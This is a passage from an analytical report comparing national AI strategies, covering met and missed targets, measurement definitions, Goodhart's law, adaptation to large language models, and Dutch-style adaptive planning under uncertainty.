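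China is the exception. Its target looked very ambitious because it required the AI industry to grow to ten times its estimated 2017 size in three years. That estimate was either too low or covered a narrower industry than later counts did, so the target may have been easier than it looked.

Grand aims are common even in strategies without such numbers. Faveri and Bhasin searched 205 countries and territories for strategies and coded 74. They read these to draw up a list of goals, approaches and principles, then recorded whether each strategy contained each item, along with the supporting text. Their main finding is that governments increasingly agree on economic competitiveness, research and ethical use, but still differ on human rights and on involving the public.

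Governments can set a target number of courses or computers for building capacity, one of the most common goals. A target for becoming an AI leader, which is almost as common a goal, practically requires a ranking. But the comparison records only whether a strategy includes a goal, so a vague wish to lead counts the same as Turkey's promise to reach the top 20 by a set date. It is good evidence of what governments want, but provides no evidence of whether they achieved it.

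### Whether the definition could shift

For seven of the thirty targets, another reasonable definition could change the verdict. Germany's depends on whether a professorship counts when it is funded or when it is filled, Japan's on whether the 250,000 refers to places or people, and France's on whether a firm counts as "helped" once it starts a diagnosis. The other four are the EU's €2 billion and 75% targets, China's trillion-yuan target and Britain's research spending target. Seven more targets cannot be measured under any definition the governments gave. Definitions or missing data therefore affect nearly half the targets, more than any other explanation does.

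China's target of a 1 trillion yuan AI industry by 2030 is the most extreme case. The institute CCID counts a much larger industry than the ministry does. Ma reports that CCID's total grew from 2 trillion to 4.77 trillion yuan at 54.1% a year. Growth at that rate takes two years, from 2023 to 2025, so on CCID's count the industry was already twice the 2030 target in 2023.

When measurement methods changed after a government had set its target, the target usually became easier to meet. British statisticians found more research, and the EU began to count all data analytics instead of only big data. But convenience doesn't explain every choice, because officials have also made targets harder to meet. The European Commission applies the 75% target to each technology separately, which the law does not require, and Britain measured its twentyfold increase in compute from a baseline ten times higher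 than one it could have used.

People can disagree even about whether a strategy has indicators. To find indicators for Brazil, Pelissari and colleagues chose 13 countries based on their AI leadership, region and level of development. South Africa had no strategy, so they searched the other 12 countries' documents for the 56 indicators on their preliminary list.

| Use of indicators | Countries |
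|---|---|
| Systematic | Argentina, Canada, Germany, Mexico, South Korea |
| Planned | France, India, United Kingdom |
| Neither | Australia, Chile, China, United States |

Some strategies have indicators that nobody can check. Argentina's lists more than 70 but gives no data source for them. One of South Korea's indicators is the economic effect of AI, the 455 trillion won mentioned earlier.

Some of the classifications are also doubtful. Pelissari and colleagues find no quantitative metrics in China's 2017 plan, which has six figures for industry size alone. They count Germany as a systematic user of metrics, but the OECD says Germany has yet to define overarching indicators. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung also noted early criticism that the German strategy lacked clear and measurable objectives. Pelissari and colleagues cite earlier research that found performance indicators in only three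 EU strategies, those of Finland, France and Hungary. The OECD later listed eight countries that track such indicators or plan to, including France but not Finland or Hungary.

### Whether large language models moved the result

LLMs explain few of the results in the table. Countries exceeded six targets, but ChatGPT came too late to explain four of those cases. Canada's partnerships, Germany's professorships and Britain's research spending were all above target before its release, and China's AI industry had passed 400 billion yuan by the end of 2022.

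India set its GPU target 16 months after ChatGPT came out, when the LLM boom was already a reason to have one. China's trillion-yuan target is the only remaining one that the boom could have affected unexpectedly, and China may have reached it about a year sooner because of the boom.

LLMs helped make one target obsolete, the €20 billion a year that the EU stopped using as a benchmark in 2024. But a year later the OECD still described it as a key target of the EU's plan.

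The effect is much larger on targets that are not yet due, particularly those for business adoption. Whether they are met in 2030 or 2034 will depend heavily on how good and how cheap LLM products become, which no ministry in Europe or Canada controls.

### Targets met for other reasons, and useful misses

Britain reached its research target through the change in statistics, which is the clearest example of a target being met for reasons unrelated to policy.

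By contrast, Canada's programme ended five chairs short of its target, but the chairs were supervising almost twice as many graduates as planned. Judging the programme only by the number of chairs would understate its results. Germany, too, almost certainly missed its spending target by a wide margin, but it got one and a half times as many professorships as it had promised.

A country can also reach an input target and get little from it, as with South Korea's public GPUs, about half of which were idle in September 2026. EUROSAI compared several international indices and found that countries that invested heavily in infrastructure, without similar progress in business or research, saw limited impact from AI. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only twelve countries and such indices often use some of the same indicators.

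The auditors suggest that governments measure outcomes instead of inputs. That is good advice, but the table gives reason for caution about setting targets for those outcomes. A government can publish the share of firms using AI every year, as Singapore does, without setting a target for it, since that share depends mostly on foreign software companies. If a government wants a target it can fairly be held responsible for, a count of things it funds is safer, provided it also reports whether anyone uses them.

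### When the target changes behaviour

A measure can also stop being a good one when it becomes a target. This is what Goodhart's law now usually means. The economist Charles Goodhart's original observation, made in 1975 about monetary policy, was that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. For example, the number of people trained is informative as long as universities run courses because students want to learn. If funding depends on that number, the easiest way to raise it may be to shorten the courses or relabel old ones.

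In the early 2000s the government expected England's ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and published ratings put heavy pressure on managers. In 2006 the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how recorded times in some services clustered just below eight minutes, with very few just above, which would be unlikely if the times were accurate. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their times. The target did help make many ambulances faster, but nobody could tell from the records by how much.

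No AI strategy in the table has a documented case like this. Japan comes closest. It has course places for most students, but nearly half of them report learning little or nothing about statistics and data. That pattern is consistent with Goodhart's law, but also with an ordinary delay between opening a course and filling it. South Korea's idle chips are similarly ambiguous. Such a case might also be found in China's provinces and cities, because many local governments set their own industry targets and sales of a phone with an AI assistant can count as AI revenue.

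One reason for the lack of cases may be weak pressure to meet the targets. Ambulance managers could lose their jobs for missing a target, while hardly anybody suffers when a country misses an AI target. It is also easier for a government to redefine or drop an awkward number than to get thousands of people to distort their work.

Distortion would also be hard to detect. The ambulance evidence came from the pattern in thousands of response times, whereas a national target produces a single figure. Results for each Japanese university or Chinese city could reveal a similar pattern if the two countries published them.

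### Who publishes results

These findings come from countries that report their results, and those countries may not be typical. According to the OECD, few EU member states have had their AI strategies externally evaluated or regularly report on them in public. More than half told the OECD that they had evaluated their strategies in some way, but these evaluations ranged from checking off completed actions to detailed studies, and many states did not publish the results. Malta, for instance, assessed the impact of its strategy but did not publish the findings. Few member states systematically track how many people take or complete AI courses, so training targets like Japan's would be hard to judge in most of Europe as well.

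The OECD relied on what governments chose to tell it and developed its method with the European Commission, whose own plan was under review. The two bodies have since written further reports together (European Commission, 2026).

The record is worse for individual programmes. Susan Aaronson studied 814 government AI initiatives from 62 countries on the OECD's policy website. Governments had evaluated less than 1% of them, according to the Elliott School of International Affairs' *Analysis finds most countries are failing to report*. Aaronson also found broken links and initiatives with no evidence of government action. This is compatible with the OECD's "more than half", because a ministry can review a whole strategy without evaluating any of its programmes.

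EUROSAI's auditors found that governments are adopting AI faster than they can prove or compare its effects, and that the governments' indicators often cover only efficiency. Even the twelve audit offices that volunteered for the project could not get an answer to every question. For example, only five countries could break down their AI budgets.

Selection could bias the table in either direction. A government that expects good news has more reason to publish, and the body running a programme tends to report the highlights. CIFAR's 2020 progress report on Canada's strategy emphasised "substantial growth", according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The later evaluation that Canadian law required was much less favourable.

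Countries with strong auditors and parliaments look worse than they would otherwise, because their missed targets are more likely to be reported. The shortfalls in Germany, Canada, France and the EU came to light largely through answers to parliament, compulsory evaluations and independent audits. China's figures come mostly from the ministry responsible for the industry and from that ministry's institutes. Turkey has no confirmed miss in the table only because it has published no results.

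The missing results leave a wide range of possible success rates. Nineteen of the thirty targets fell due by the end of 2026.

| Verdict on the 19 targets due by the end of 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Met, probably met or overshot | 6 |
| Missed or probably missed | 3 |
| Met or missed, depending on the definition | 2 |
| Replaced before its date | 2 |
| Not measurable | 6 |

Countries reached between six and 14 of the 19 targets, or from just under a third to about three-quarters, depending on how many of the eight unclear cases were successes. This range doesn't apply to the rest of the world, where most strategies are less well documented than these.

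## Which strategies adapted best to large language models

France redirected money fastest, seven months after ChatGPT's release, and Singapore was the first to replace its whole strategy. Canada's earlier spending on researchers kept its value best, but the government was slow to supply them with computers. No government did well on everything, and luck and circumstances may explain as much of the differences between them as planning does.

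A strategy is robust if it still serves its purpose after a change its drafters did not expect. Outsiders can observe four signs of this: how many months passed between November 2022 and a formal change of strategy, how much money the government redirected, whether earlier investments were usable for LLMs, and whether the old targets were still meaningful. These signs describe how a government responded but don't measure whether the country benefited.

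Several governments acted long before they rewrote their strategies, so the table gives separate times for the first response and the new plan. The first response is the earliest official decision that changed priorities or funding. The new plan is a nationwide strategy or action plan.

| Case | First response (months) | New plan (months) | Money for LLMs or compute | Earlier investments usable | Old targets still meaningful |
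|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 7 | 27 | €136 million, redirected | Yes, the Jean Zay supercomputer | Mostly replaced or never measurable |
| United States | 11 | 32 | No figure | Yes, the 2022 chip law | None adopted |
| United Kingdom | 12 or fewer | 26 | £2 billion planned for all public compute | Researchers probably, computers no | Partly |
| Singapore | 13 | 13 | S$70 million | Partly | Replaced |
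| Germany | 13 or fewer | 48 | No separate figure | Professors probably | Yes |
| Japan | 13 or fewer | 37 | No figure | Unknown, courses untested | Yes |
| European Union | 14 | 29 | Nearly €4 billion, partly redirected | Supercomputers, after a change in the rules | Adoption yes, investment no |
| China | 16 | 33 | No figure | Research yes, chips scarce | Yes, but already passed |
| India | 16 | 16 | 103.7 billion rupees, new | Little to reuse | Few set |
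| Canada | 17 | 43 | C$2 billion, new | Researchers yes, computers no | Yes, but set low |
| Turkey | 20 | 20 | No figure | Unknown | Never measurable |
| South Korea | 22 | 22 | About 2 trillion won for one batch of GPUs | Little | Ranks yes, economic effect no |

(The American 11 months refers to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. China's 16 months refers to the premier's announcement of AI Plus in March 2024.)

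The order depends heavily on which date one uses. Germany was among the earlier governments to respond but the last to publish a new plan. Early announcements can also be slow to take effect. France committed its €58 million for open models and data a year after announcing it, and India received its first bids for GPUs ten months after approving the programme.

The money column gives the weakest evidence of adaptation. Four governments have no figure, and most of the others announced new money, which shows that they could afford to respond but not that their existing plans were flexible. Only France has an audited sum that officials moved from other AI work, equal to 13% of that phase's final budget.

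### The best case for each style

Fixed numerical plans, such as those of China, Turkey and the EU, give many organisations a shared target. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers, investors and governments came to plan around it, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A number can therefore help organisations coordinate even if nobody has good grounds for it as a forecast. It also makes failure easier to see, as happened with Germany's promise of €5 billion.

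But chip makers kept to Moore's law because any company that fell behind would lose customers. Ministries face no such pressure, so they may not coordinate in the same way.

Capacity-building programmes have the advantage of starting early. Research groups and computing sites take years to build, and a government that waits until it knows what it needs will get them too late. Sarma and colleagues recommend funding this capacity steadily, however fast one expects AI to advance, and they prefer investing in expertise and institutions to betting on a particular technical design. Canada's research chairs fit that description well. But a programme can run for years without anyone noticing that it lacks something essential, which in Canada's case was compute.

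A government that expects to be wrong and revises its strategy often, as Singapore and Britain do, can correct its mistakes early. But even if each revision is sensible, after three of them it can be hard to tell whether the original purpose was achieved. Singapore has partly avoided this problem by keeping its target of 15,000 practitioners alongside newer goals, whereas France dropped its yearly student targets a year before they were due. Revision can also cause delays. Britain lost about a year by cancelling a supercomputer and then reviving it.

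Scenario-based planning allows governments to prepare for events whose likelihood they can't agree on. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners routinely work out responses to an attack without first agreeing on its odds. They add that preparing for an uncomfortable future often produces tools that also work in milder ones. The arrival of LLMs doesn't show how well this approach adapts, because none of the twelve strategies was built on scenarios. The British and Canadian scenario exercises came after ChatGPT and were separate from the national plans.

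### Planning without agreed odds

Methods for planning under deep uncertainty come mostly from water management, transport and defence. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes their shared approach, which is to take the actions needed now and watch for changes that call for new decisions.

One group of methods looks for actions that do acceptably in many futures. Suppose a ministry can buy 20,000 chips now, wait, or prepare a site and buy chips in yearly batches. It scores each option from 0 to 10 in three futures. (The scores are invented.)

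| Option | AI stalls | AI improves steadily | AI leaps ahead | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy everything now | 2 | 7 | 10 | 6.3 | 5 |
| Wait | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4.3 | 9 |
| Prepare a site, buy in batches | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.0 | 3 |

Regret is how far an option falls short of the best option in the same future. If AI stalls, for instance, buying everything now scores 2 and waiting scores 7, so the regret of buying now is 5. Buying in batches is always close to the best choice, though it isn't the best in any of the three futures.

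Buying everything now has a slightly higher average, but the average is a good guide only if the three futures are equally likely, and nobody knows whether they are. The regret method doesn't depend on how likely each future is, but it does depend on which futures the ministry includes. If the ministry leaves out the future in which AI leaps ahead, waiting does as well as buying in batches.

Another method, assumption-based planning, starts by listing the assumptions that must hold for a plan to work. Planners then choose signposts that would show if an assumption was failing. Each signpost has a critical value that, when reached, signals the need to act or reconsider the plan. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* combines such signposts with a map of possible sequences of actions, so planners can see which later choices each step would leave open.

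The signal has to come early enough to be useful:

latest date to decide = date the current measure stops being enough − time needed to put the next one in place

For example, suppose a dike is safe until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and raising the dike takes 15 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the dike is safe for 50 years and the government can wait 35 years before deciding. At 2.5 centimetres a year, it is safe for 20 years and the government has only five years to decide. The government needs to start measuring the rise now, even though it doesn't need to know yet which rate is right.

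### How the Dutch plan for floods

The Netherlands uses this approach in its Delta Programme, which protects the country from flooding and secures its fresh water. The planners tested measures against four scenarios of climate and economic change. They chose modest steps for the near term and kept larger ones as options for later. For fresh water, one near-term step is to enlarge a supply channel near Gouda to carry 15 cubic metres a second. If the rivers become saltier, engineers can enlarge it again to carry 24.

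The plan also states its assumptions. One is that the Rhine can never carry more than 18,000 cubic metres of water a second into the Netherlands, because a larger flood would spill over in Germany first. This assumption would fail if Germany built higher dikes, so the Dutch watch what happens upstream.

A Signal Group of ten experts looks out for such changes. It tracks sea level globally as well as along the Dutch coast, because the global average fluctuates less and should reveal a change in trend sooner. The group warned that the sea might be rising faster than the plan assumed. According to the Delta Programme's *The approach*, an official summary, this warning led the responsible minister to start a long-term research programme on sea-level rise in 2019. The government therefore sought more evidence before spending money on higher dikes.

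The programme reports to parliament every year and reviews its main decisions every six years. It is better evidence that a government can plan this way than that the method works. Some people involved doubted that it needed a separate signal system besides the scenarios and the six-yearly review. *Governance of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* (2021), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, noted that ten years after the approach was introduced, little was known about how it worked in practice.

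Water also changes much more slowly than AI. The second six-yearly review began in mid-2023 and forms the basis of the programme for 2027, according to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from the regional water authority HHNK. The software tasks that leading AI models can complete went from minutes to hours in length in just under two years. Britain's revived supercomputer will take about two years to build. If AI can change that much while a government builds one machine, few signals will come early enough, and Haasnoot and colleagues themselves note that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal. An AI ministry would have to rely more on measures it can activate quickly, such as renting compute.

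### Measuring progress and watching for change

The Dutch example helps with the dispute between the EU's auditors, who wanted performance indicators specific to AI, and the European Commission, which feared that such indicators would go out of date. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish retrospective monitoring, which checks whether a government did what it planned and whether that worked, from anticipatory monitoring, which checks whether the plan is still the right one. The Dutch have a separate group for each. The auditors were asking for retrospective monitoring, and the Commission's worry is a reason to add anticipatory monitoring rather than have neither.

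The Commission's worry is justified when an indicator measures the technology itself. Sarma and colleagues describe what happened to MMLU, a 2020 test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%, against roughly 90% for human experts. Three years later GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the leading models have since scored so close together that the test barely separates them. A ministry that had chosen MMLU to track national progress would soon have needed a replacement.

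Indicators that measure use stay relevant for longer. The Council of the European Union suggested sending a questionnaire to EU-funded projects after their grants end, to learn whether anyone was still trying to exploit the results. A short questionnaire would add little to the burdens the Council wanted to avoid.

Indicators of use have a different weakness: they lag. The Commission relied on the 2023 survey when it lowered its projection for AI use, just before business adoption jumped. Haasnoot and colleagues would call the survey a performance signpost, since it shows how far a plan is meeting its objective. They recommend combining such signposts with others that track outside causes of change, which usually move first. For AI adoption, one such signpost could be the price of using a leading model.

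### Which AI strategies contain any of this

Most of the elements appear somewhere in the twelve cases, but rarely together.

| Element | Closest example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Actions useful in many futures | Canada's research chairs, tied to no topic | A test against different futures |
| Named assumptions | The EU's assumption that AI would spread like big data | A signpost to show when it failed |
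| Signposts | The Pentagon's comparisons with rival countries' use of AI | A gap large enough to require a change |
| Dated review | The EU's legal duty to review its digital targets by June 2026 | The review, postponed to 2027 |
| Contingency plan | Germany's support for European models in case it has to switch | Evidence that they would be good enough |
| Scenarios | Britain's five futures for 2030 | A link to the targets in its AI plan |

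None of the twelve governments has published a named assumption together with a signpost to watch and a critical value that would prompt a revision, although this takes almost no effort. For example, the Commission could have written in 2023 that its projection assumed firms need large data sets to use AI, and that it would revise the projection if a survey found many firms using AI without them.

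It is less clear what governments should do when AI reaches a critical value. Sarma and colleagues want governments to set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. But they advise against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, because planners can't know in advance what the right response will be. They also observe that AI has already passed professional exams and other striking thresholds, none of which changed policy much on its own. This could equally support stricter triggers, since a government can ignore a signal that doesn't require it to act. A reasonable compromise would be to require the government to publish a decision within, say, three months, even if it decides to change nothing.

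Azin and Zandhessami give a more favourable picture of how much governments plan for different futures. They report that 80% of the national strategies they examined used expert panels, 65% scanned for emerging developments and 55% developed scenarios. These figures need caution, because the study gives its sample only as "15-20" strategies and counts a method as used even when a document applies it without naming it. The sample is probably 20, the number in the study's table, since the percentages are all multiples of five. Ten of the 20 are first strategies of countries compared here, and none of those ten seems to set out alternative futures as the British scenarios do. If so, at least one of the 11 strategies implied by the 55% must have been counted as using scenarios only under the study's looser definition.

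Every strategy in the study's table also predates ChatGPT, so the study can't show how governments planned afterwards, but it does allow a rough check on whether elaborate foresight helped. Azin and Zandhessami class France and Singapore as "state-directed", the group they rate lowest for the sophistication of its foresight but highest for connecting foresight to action. France was the quickest government to redirect money, and Singapore was the quickest to replace a strategy. Two countries are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that a forecast helps only if someone has to act on it.

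### Other explanations

The table of responses does not show that one style of planning is better than another, because the cases differ in too many other ways. Singapore is a city-state with a single level of government, while the EU has to coordinate 27 member states. Wealth affects how much a government can spend, but it doesn't explain speed very well, since India had a new programme within 16 months and Germany, a richer country, needed 48 for a full plan. Leading AI companies also matter a great deal. The United States benefited from LLMs mainly because American firms built them, and South Korea's large chip agreement depends mostly on companies that want the chips for their own use.

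Timing also affected how well countries adapted. When ChatGPT was released, France had barely started spending its second-phase budget. Japan had revised its strategy only months earlier and had less reason to start again. Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, which probably made adapting harder, but the government had already gone two years without producing a new strategy.

Comparisons within a country avoid some of these problems, because its size, wealth and companies stay the same. Germany's research ministry published its own action plan in 2023, three years before the government as a whole produced one. In Canada, researchers with flexible funding could change topic immediately, while buying computers for them ran one to two years late. Both examples suggest that speed depends more on how many organisations have to agree than on the style of the strategy. They are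 not clean comparisons, though, because buying hardware takes longer than changing a research topic under any strategy.

Hindsight also affects the choice of measures, which favour countries that had deep-learning researchers and large computers in 2022 because LLMs turned out to need both. LLMs made Japan's 2019 focus on AI for physical work look like a mistake, but South Korea has since made physical AI a goal. If the unexpected breakthrough of 2022 had been in robotics, Japan might have ranked near the top.

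### The next shock

A strategy that coped with LLMs may not cope with later advances in AI. AI agents would mainly test how governments measure adoption and skills. The EU's adoption figure, for instance, would hardly change if firms went from drafting letters with AI to having agents run their accounts departments. Agents could also make courses on instructing chatbots less useful. Singapore's "AI bilingual" training may hold up better, since someone who knows the profession still has to check the work.

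A fall in AI investment would affect the national plans differently. France's €109 billion for data centres and the US$10 billion that Turkey expects would both come from private investors, who could withdraw. India's government owns none of the chips it subsidises, so it would lose little if their price collapsed, unless the companies that own them closed. Governments that had delayed buying computers could get them more cheaply, and Germany's delay might then seem wise. Canada's research chairs have public funding for five years at a time and could continue much as before.
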